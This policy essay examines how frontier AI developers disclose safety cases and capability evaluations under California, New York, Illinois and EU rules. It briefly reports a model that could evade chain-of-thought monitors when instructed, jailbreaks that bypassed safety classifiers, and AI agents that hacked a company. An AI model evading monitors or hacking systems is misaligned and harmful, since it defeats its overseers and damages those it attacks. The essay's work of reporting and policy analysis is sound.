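# Public disclosure of frontier AI developers' safety cases and capability evaluations

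## What developers know about their models, and who else wants to know it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe, or cause one itself without being asked. What they learn stays private unless they choose to share it or a law requires them to. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules that require developers to publish some of this information and file some of it with a public authority. Each set of rules defines the companies it covers differently. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for instance, a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

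### How a test becomes a release decision

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do in a dangerous field. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the fields that most often worry developers: biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research itself. In a cyberattack evaluation, the testers might give the model a program with a known flaw and count how often it writes code that exploits the flaw. A low count is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Trying to bring it out, through better prompts, software tools, further training or repeated attempts, is called elicitation. Anthropic (2026) records in the public history of its safety policy that some of its early evaluations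 lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it judged the risk of having substantially underestimated the model's abilities to be low.

To interpret an evaluation result, a developer compares it with a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring what it does, or limiting who may use it. If the model falls short of the threshold, the developer releases it with ordinary protections. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer withholds it until the developer judges the stronger safeguards good enough. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies.

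OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 followed this pattern. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattack capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

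In further tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the test material had reached the model in training, so it assembled 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that work, Astra also found and used two zero-days. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical and described the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), against 59% for its predecessor. Automatic classifiers and monitors backed up the refusals, and only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions at first. OpenAI concluded that these measures sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Two days later it began the release with a limited set of organisations,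 as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Nearly everything an outsider can know about that decision comes from the company that made it. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model failed to refuse about one disallowed request in twelve. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of those requests the classifiers and monitors then catch, and the announcement of 1 September gave no combined figure. On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating content into its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a weakness in a safeguard it was relying on, though it was still largely free to choose how much detail to give.

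### Four documents that are easy to confuse

Developers put this kind of information into four types of documents, and a reader who confuses them will look for answers in the wrong place.

A frontier AI framework is a published policy that explains how a developer plans to handle catastrophic risk, whichever model it builds next. In it, the developer sets thresholds and promises safeguards. Frameworks change, so the date of a promise matters. Anthropic, for example, issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026.

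A system card describes what a company tested in a particular model, what it found and which safeguards it added. Companies normally publish the card when they release the model. US state laws call the compulsory version a transparency report, and California accepts a system card in its place. A system card can change after release, as when OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's on 29 September, almost four weeks after launch.

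A risk report gives a company's best estimate of the danger its models, taken together, pose now, whether or not that danger is acceptable. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier models it uses only in-house. The company has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and acknowledge any risk it considers significant in absolute terms.

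In a safety case, a developer argues step by step that its system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, and gives evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress that a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly otherwise. They also stress that a developer can't rely only on having followed its own framework, but must justify the framework too.

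The Astra documents illustrate Buhl and colleagues' last point. A company can truthfully report that its model crossed a threshold and that the developer then applied the safeguards it had promised, but a sceptic may still ask why the threshold sits where it does, or why those safeguards are enough. Unlike a system card, a safety case has to address both questions.

### Who would use the information

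Regulators have the most obvious use for this information. They can check whether a company did what its framework promised, compare companies, and penalise one that misled them. They can also hold material too sensitive to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how government testers in Britain and the United States examined non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, which the companies had given them. The testers found ways to bypass the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The paper is chiefly concerned with models that developers use internally, for AI research or for training the next model. Governments can learn little about these uses unless the developer tells them, because customers never see them.

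Outside researchers look for mistakes. A published method and result give them a claim to test, and a series of results lets them track sudden jumps in capability. But some work requires access that a public report can't replace. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR researcher who used such access to spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

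Business customers have more mundane concerns, which the literature on disclosure mostly overlooks. A firm that builds on a model needs to know what the model will refuse and when a safeguard will interrupt it. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no apparent connection to security, and that for software connected directly to the model, the task would simply stop. A company planning to leave an AI agent running overnight would want to know this before signing a contract, along with the rate of false alarms, which the warning did not include.

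Capability thresholds matter to investors because they can affect future revenue. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for weeks because of one. Governments can also restrict who uses a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study covering state and international rules up to June 2026, reports that the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. An investor who had followed the published evaluations of Mythos's ability to find software flaws would at least have known that such a restriction was possible.

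Members of the public rarely read exploit benchmarks themselves. They learn about the results from journalists, campaigners and elected representatives, and can use them to decide what to demand of a company or a legislature. Publication also creates a dated record of what a company said. Charnock and colleagues count this among the main benefits of disclosure, because anyone can compare the company's later claims and conduct with that record. A confidential filing creates a record too, but only the authority that holds it can make the comparison.

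Publishing everything would serve some of these readers, but it would also help attackers and rivals. Precise details of a safeguard can help an attacker get round it, and details of how a company uses its models internally can help a rival copy the method. Charnock and colleagues add that if a developer revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own. They recommend summaries for the public and details for regulators and trusted third parties. That seems a sensible starting point, but developers would write the summaries themselves, and they have reason to keep them vague to protect their reputations as well as for safety.

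### From pledges to statutes

Companies promised the same two-level arrangement before any law required it. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. In those cases, they would still share more with trusted bodies such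 as their home governments.

The commitments contained no penalty for a company that did nothing. METR's December 2025 list of published policies includes only ten of the sixteen original signatories, though it was not an audit of the pledge. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung are among the six missing.

California's legislature had meanwhile passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if their models caused harm, and to be able to shut their models down, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and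 that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that the result could be a "false sense of security". He did not dispute that the state should act before a catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, which appeared in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. On 7 July, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and, with each new model, a system card. They could redact sensitive passages if they gave a reason, and lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal. Anthropic argued that a statute would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures that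 were still voluntary. It also had an interest in the proposal, which would have required roughly what Anthropic already did. CSIS ranks the proposal among the lightest of the nine schemes it compared. Anthropic's two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* also defines catastrophic risk as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats plus harm from models acting against the intentions of their developers and users. This leaves a conspicuous gap, because the definition excludes a person deliberately using a model for a cyberattack, which is half of what OpenAI was guarding against with Astra.

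Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The new law mainly requires developers to describe what they do, whereas SB 1047 would have made them liable for harm and required them to build in a means of shutdown. The legislature said it acted because publishing a framework had become common practice, but not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic had suggested $100 million as an example. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026, while the European Union built its own reporting duties around a code of practice.

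These laws require frontier developers to publish something, but they are much less clear about what a public report must contain for outsiders to be able to check its conclusions. One possible precedent is European insurance, where insurers publish an annual report on their solvency and give their supervisor a fuller, confidential one. However, an insurer can express its safety margin as a capital ratio, and an AI developer has no such number. Another question is what the public documents, and the scorecards that independent groups compile from them, add once a regulator has its own files.

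## What the law requires developers to publish, and what goes only to regulators

California's SB 53 is the best guide to what developers in the United States must disclose, because it has applied since January 2026 and the New York and Illinois laws follow it closely. In all three states, a large developer publishes its safety policy and a report on each new model, and sends officials a smaller set of reports that the public never sees. In the European Union, by contrast, a developer writes its fullest document for the regulator and has to publish a summary only under a loose condition.

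### Whom SB 53 covers

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a company's obligations depend on its training compute and revenue. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that makes a company a frontier developer, so a company can reach it by further training an existing model. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Nearly all the safety disclosure requirements apply to this group.

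A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one faces none if it fails to do these things. Few companies without large revenues can afford to train a frontier model, but a start-up funded by investors might. The Department of Technology has to review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, which gives the legislature a way to close this gap.

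"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in the law. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
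- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

On a plain reading, SB 53's wording on cyberattacks excludes attacks in which a person oversees the model, however much damage they do. This would leave out an attack by a criminal gang that uses a model as a skilled assistant and directs each step. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a federal law had much the same gap. Developers can still report this kind of misuse, as OpenAI did for Astra, but SB 53 doesn't require them to.

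### What a large developer publishes in California

The main public document is the frontier AI framework, which a large developer must post on its website. It must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. These include how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the developer's internal governance, its use of outside assessors and of national or international standards, its response to incidents, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft or tampering. Finally, the developer must explain when it updates the framework and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

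The law sets no threshold of its own and no limit on acceptable risk, but a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies, points out that this makes the security practices a company announces legally binding too. The rule makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is an improvement on the Seoul commitments. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, since "we will assess the model appropriately" is much harder to break than "we will run these four tests before release".

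A developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. It can therefore lawfully weaken a commitment if it publishes its reasons.

The other public document is the transparency report, which developers must publish before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework.

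Developers have some control over when they must publish a transparency report. Each company decides when a modified model is different enough to need one, and must explain in its framework how it decides. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation, so a model that stays inside the company never requires a report, even if it is the company's most dangerous.

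### What only officials see

Under SB 53, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and reports to the office in writing.

There is a good case for wanting this information. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Narayan also notes that most of the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on an unreleased research model. But the duty covers only a summary of assessments the developer has made, and how often and how thoroughly it makes them depends on its framework.

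Frontier developers of any size must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
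- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most near misses fall outside this list. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model and nobody got hurt, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft. Only the last category covers events that have not yet caused harm, and the developer must decide for itself whether a model's deception amounted to a materially higher risk. The form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

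The California Public Records Act normally gives Californians a right to request documents that state agencies hold. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use reports and reports from employees who work on catastrophic risk. The legislature said that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is plausible for a description of an unfixed security hole, but less convincing for a two-year-old incident that the developer has fixed, which stays exempt because the exemption has no expiry date.

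The state will publish some information about some of these files. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Both reports go to the legislature and the governor. They may have to omit a lot of detail to preserve anonymity, because so few companies train models of this size that an informed reader could often guess which one had the incident.

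Internal-use summaries are disclosed even less. The annual reports don't have to cover them. The law lets officials share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it has no matching provision for internal-use summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict those to staff with a specific need to know. The public can read the passage in each framework on how the developer approaches risks from internal use, but can't learn from the state what the developer found.

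### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as very similar to California's SB 53, except that developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days and must write more detailed frameworks. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The department is an unusual choice for overseeing AI safety, but it already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to companies that publish one account of their condition and file another in confidence. In California, the equivalent confidential filings go to an agency that mainly handles emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires.

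Narayan proposes that New York share confidential AI safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. He thinks the state could do this without a new law. If this worked, more officials could compare companies' filings, but the public would see no more than before.

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's law and New York's amended one. According to the National Law Review, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework until 2028. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours.

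From 2027, a large developer must also keep a disclosure statement on file with the emergency agency before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. The statement identifies the company and gives its business locations in the state, certain facts about its ownership, and a contact for regulators. It lets the state know which companies its law applies to, but contains nothing about the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

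The more important addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that no other American jurisdiction requires one. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and a high-level summary. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the section and how good its internal controls are. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework.

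The Senate's version also required large developers to make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, to help others verify claims about models. This is the closest any of the three states has come to standardising the reports. The format would help researchers collect results from several companies automatically, but it wouldn't make the results comparable, because each company could still choose which tests to run and how to describe them.

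### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. A developer can show that it complies by following the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and may face more requests for information.

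The Code's list of risks overlaps with California's, but it also includes harmful manipulation, and it covers cyber offence even when humans meaningfully oversee the model. Its incident rules are also broader, and its reporting deadlines vary with the type of incident. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft of model weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt. After its first report, the signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days. EU officials should therefore learn much more about an incident than California officials, who are guaranteed only a short and plain statement.

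The Model Report, the Code's central document, comes closer to a safety case than anything else these four regimes require. The developer gives it to the Commission's AI Office when bringing a model to market. It describes the model, the risks the developer identified, how the developer evaluated them, the results, and the safeguards adopted. The developer must also justify its decision to go ahead by explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and what safety margin it allowed. The report also includes any reports from independent external evaluators.

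The public has no right to read what developers submit to the Commission. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives. Under the Code's measure on public transparency, a signatory publishes a summarised version of its framework and Model Reports only if and to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Even then, it can remove material to protect its safeguards or sensitive commercial information.

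This condition is hard to apply. One could argue that publication is always necessary to assess systemic risks, because outside researchers catch mistakes that the developer and the regulator both miss. A developer could equally argue that it is never necessary, because the AI Office has the whole report and can assess the risks itself. The developer makes the initial judgement, and it would obviously prefer not to publish. In practice, the American laws may lead companies to publish anyway, because a company that has to publish a transparency report in California gains little by withholding a similar summary in Europe.

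### The four regimes compared

| Item | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public, with more detail | Public from 2028 | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Basic facts about a new model | Public | Public | Public | In the Model Report to the AI Office |
| Results of catastrophic-risk assessments | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary | Full results to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
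| Full justification for accepting the risk | Not required | Not required | Not required | In the Model Report to the AI Office |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential summary | Confidential summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No separate summary |
| Serious incidents | Confidential, within 15 days | Confidential, within 72 hours | Confidential, within 72 hours | Confidential, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
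| Independent compliance audit | Not required | Not required | Public with redactions, from 2028 | Not required, but external evaluators' reports go to the AI Office |
| Government's own report on incidents | Yearly from 2027, anonymised | Yearly | Yearly from 2029, anonymised | No equivalent in the Code |

Nearly everything the American state laws require developers to publish is a summary or a description of policy. None of the three laws requires a developer to publish a full safety case, or even to write one. In California, a company's framework describes how it reviews its safeguards in general, and its transparency report summarises what it found for one model. The company does not have to connect the two with an argument that this model, with these safeguards, is safe enough to release.

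The California legislature wrote in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The law makes reporting mandatory, but it contains no template, list of tests or definition of a summary. Under the law, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practices.

A large developer could touch on all four summaries that SB 53 requires in a single paragraph on catastrophic risk in its system card. The developer might report that it tested the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its framework, that the model stayed below every threshold, that one outside firm tested it for two weeks, and that the usual safeguards were in place. A court might find this too thin, but would have very little in the statute to judge it by. OpenAI's documents on Astra go far beyond this. They report refusal rates and admit a weakness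 in OpenAI's monitoring, neither of which SB 53 specifically required.

A regulator can prescribe the headings of a report without prescribing the tests. It could, for example, require every developer to state how much effort it put into elicitation, and leave the choice of method to the company. Leaving the format open is also defensible, because a template from 2024 might have devoted pages to benchmarks that every new model now passes. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the free-market think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

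### Enforcement so far

In California, only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which depends on the seriousness of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. In Illinois and New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Fines of this size won't deter companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a lawsuit accusing one of misleading the public about a catastrophic risk might, because customers and investors would read it.

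*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. It quotes Newsom's remark that the bill he had signed "does a little, not enough". SB 53 does protect whistleblowers by letting employees who work on catastrophic risk sue and seek an injunction if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation.

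A year after the law passed, California was still deciding how to apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat basic questions as open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. On that view, a slow start is acceptable if the evidence is good enough to use.

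The secrecy rules make it difficult for outsiders to judge this first year. California's first annual report on incidents isn't due until January 2027, so in December 2026 the public can't find out from the state how many incident reports developers have filed, if any. No one outside the Office of Emergency Services can check whether the internal-use summaries arrived on time. The attorney general could also have privately warned a company without the public knowing.

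The European Commission has stronger enforcement powers, but they took effect only on 2 August 2026, although signatories were supposed to follow the Code from August 2025. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk or, if necessary, to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore check a Model Report against the model itself, while an American reader of a transparency report can only compare it with the company's other publications.

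### Congress and the threat of pre-emption

No federal law yet requires frontier developers to publish their safety cases or capability evaluations, or to file them with regulators. In *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a lawyer's survey from November 2026, Tam reports that the Trump administration has largely preferred voluntary measures, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and that several bipartisan bills in Congress would impose compulsory ones but haven't become law.

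The bills differ over who would see the information. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile commentary, says the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their models before deployment. The government would act as gatekeeper and keep the information confidential.

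The FRONTIER Act relies more on publication. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. In *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist called it the strongest and most comprehensive federal proposal so far. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuse on X, the bill would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit of whether they follow it. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

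None of the state laws has an independent assessor answer that question. A developer has to answer it in a safety case, but an auditor can check compliance without addressing it. The newsletter's main concern is that a developer might wait months for a verdict if only a few firms qualify as assessors. Representative Josh Gottheimer objects instead that third-party audits alone are not enough, and he wants the government itself to review the most advanced models.

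Congress could also pre-empt state AI laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and tied some broadband funding to a "minimally burdensome" national standard. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the larger threat to these laws comes from Congress.

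In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it pre-empts state AI laws so broadly. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower. Some proposals spare "generally applicable" state laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* concludes that a court would probably not put SB 53 in that category, because it imposes new duties specifically on AI companies.

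Some in the industry support federal pre-emption of state rules on public disclosure. In the autumn of 2026, a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, defended it, arguing that common federal standards make sense in areas such as public disclosure of testing and incident reporting, while states should keep a role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators. The blogger Zvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic had long said Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that this draft did not provide one.

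Cimino has a point about disclosure, because a single federal report in a fixed format would be easier to compare than three state versions with slightly different rules, and it would cover developers nationwide. But its value would depend on what Congress required in it. If Congress removed the state duties and put little in their place, American developers could again decide for themselves how much to publish. In 2025, Anthropic wanted a statute to prevent that.

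In the meantime, the federal government has acted case by case. It imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. A developer that settles a dispute this way may have to show officials a great deal about its model, but it has no duty to publish that information.

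## What a published capability evaluation must contain to be checkable

A claim such as "the model does not reach our threshold for biological weapons" is much harder to check than its opposite. One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but testers who conclude that it can't have to persuade readers that they asked the right questions, tried hard enough to get answers, and would have recognised a dangerous result.

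An evaluation is checkable if a competent outsider could find a serious mistake in it by reading the report. The outsider need not be able to repeat the test, which is often impossible because the developer used a private version of the model or private questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out a reporting standard with such readers in mind, developed with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each of its 28 criteria awards half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a stricter one. The first edition covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score) on chemical and biological weapons, though McCaslin and colleagues expect it to extend easily to other fields. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report gives readers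 enough detail to see what is wrong with it.

### Which model, and how many attempts

A model's name doesn't identify which version was tested. Developers save many versions during training, and the one they test may differ from the one they release. STREAM requires developers to make clear whether the two are identical and, if they aren't, to estimate how much their capabilities differ.

Versions of the same model are easily mixed up, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.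 The Decoder reported that the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A claim that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on this test would therefore be right for one version of Mythos Preview and apparently wrong for the other. Sceptics did compare the two models, according to the research group Epoch AI, and took their similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated.

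Ten attempts are too few to establish that a model's ability has doubled when its successes rise from 3 to 6. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is about 7%, the success rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times. The upper limit is about 65%, the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer. The same calculation for 6 successes in 10 gives 26% to 88%.

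These intervals overlap substantially. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance alone would divide the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. If AISI had run each version 100 times and got the same proportions, the intervals would have been roughly 21% to 40% and 50% to 70%, and luck would not have been a reasonable explanation for the gap.

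The control-system result is another reason to think the newer version really was better. Reporting average progress can also help, because it includes steps completed in failed attempts, which a count of successes leaves out. In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Long cyber tests are expensive, so developers will often have only a handful of attempts to report. They should publish the number of attempts, the interval and the partial results together.

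### What the testers asked, and how hard they tried

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Claude report included results from a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". A reader can't tell from that label whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan and reason. The difference matters because a model that does well on planning and reasoning questions might be able to help somebody build a weapon, whereas good recall shows only that it has learned a lot of biology.

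One sample question would clear up much of this. STREAM requires at least one sample question and answer, and lets developers black out the dangerous parts. For full credit, they must also explain whether the sample is typical of the test. None of the three reports included a sample question.

Elicitation is harder to describe briefly. AISI allowed each attempt on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was still improving when it hit that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget. Its success rate of 3 in 10 therefore applies only to that budget, and a well-funded attacker might do better. In other respects the test was easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI explained both the token limit and the lack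 of defences, so readers can see that the result probably understates the model's ability because of the first and overstates it because of the second.

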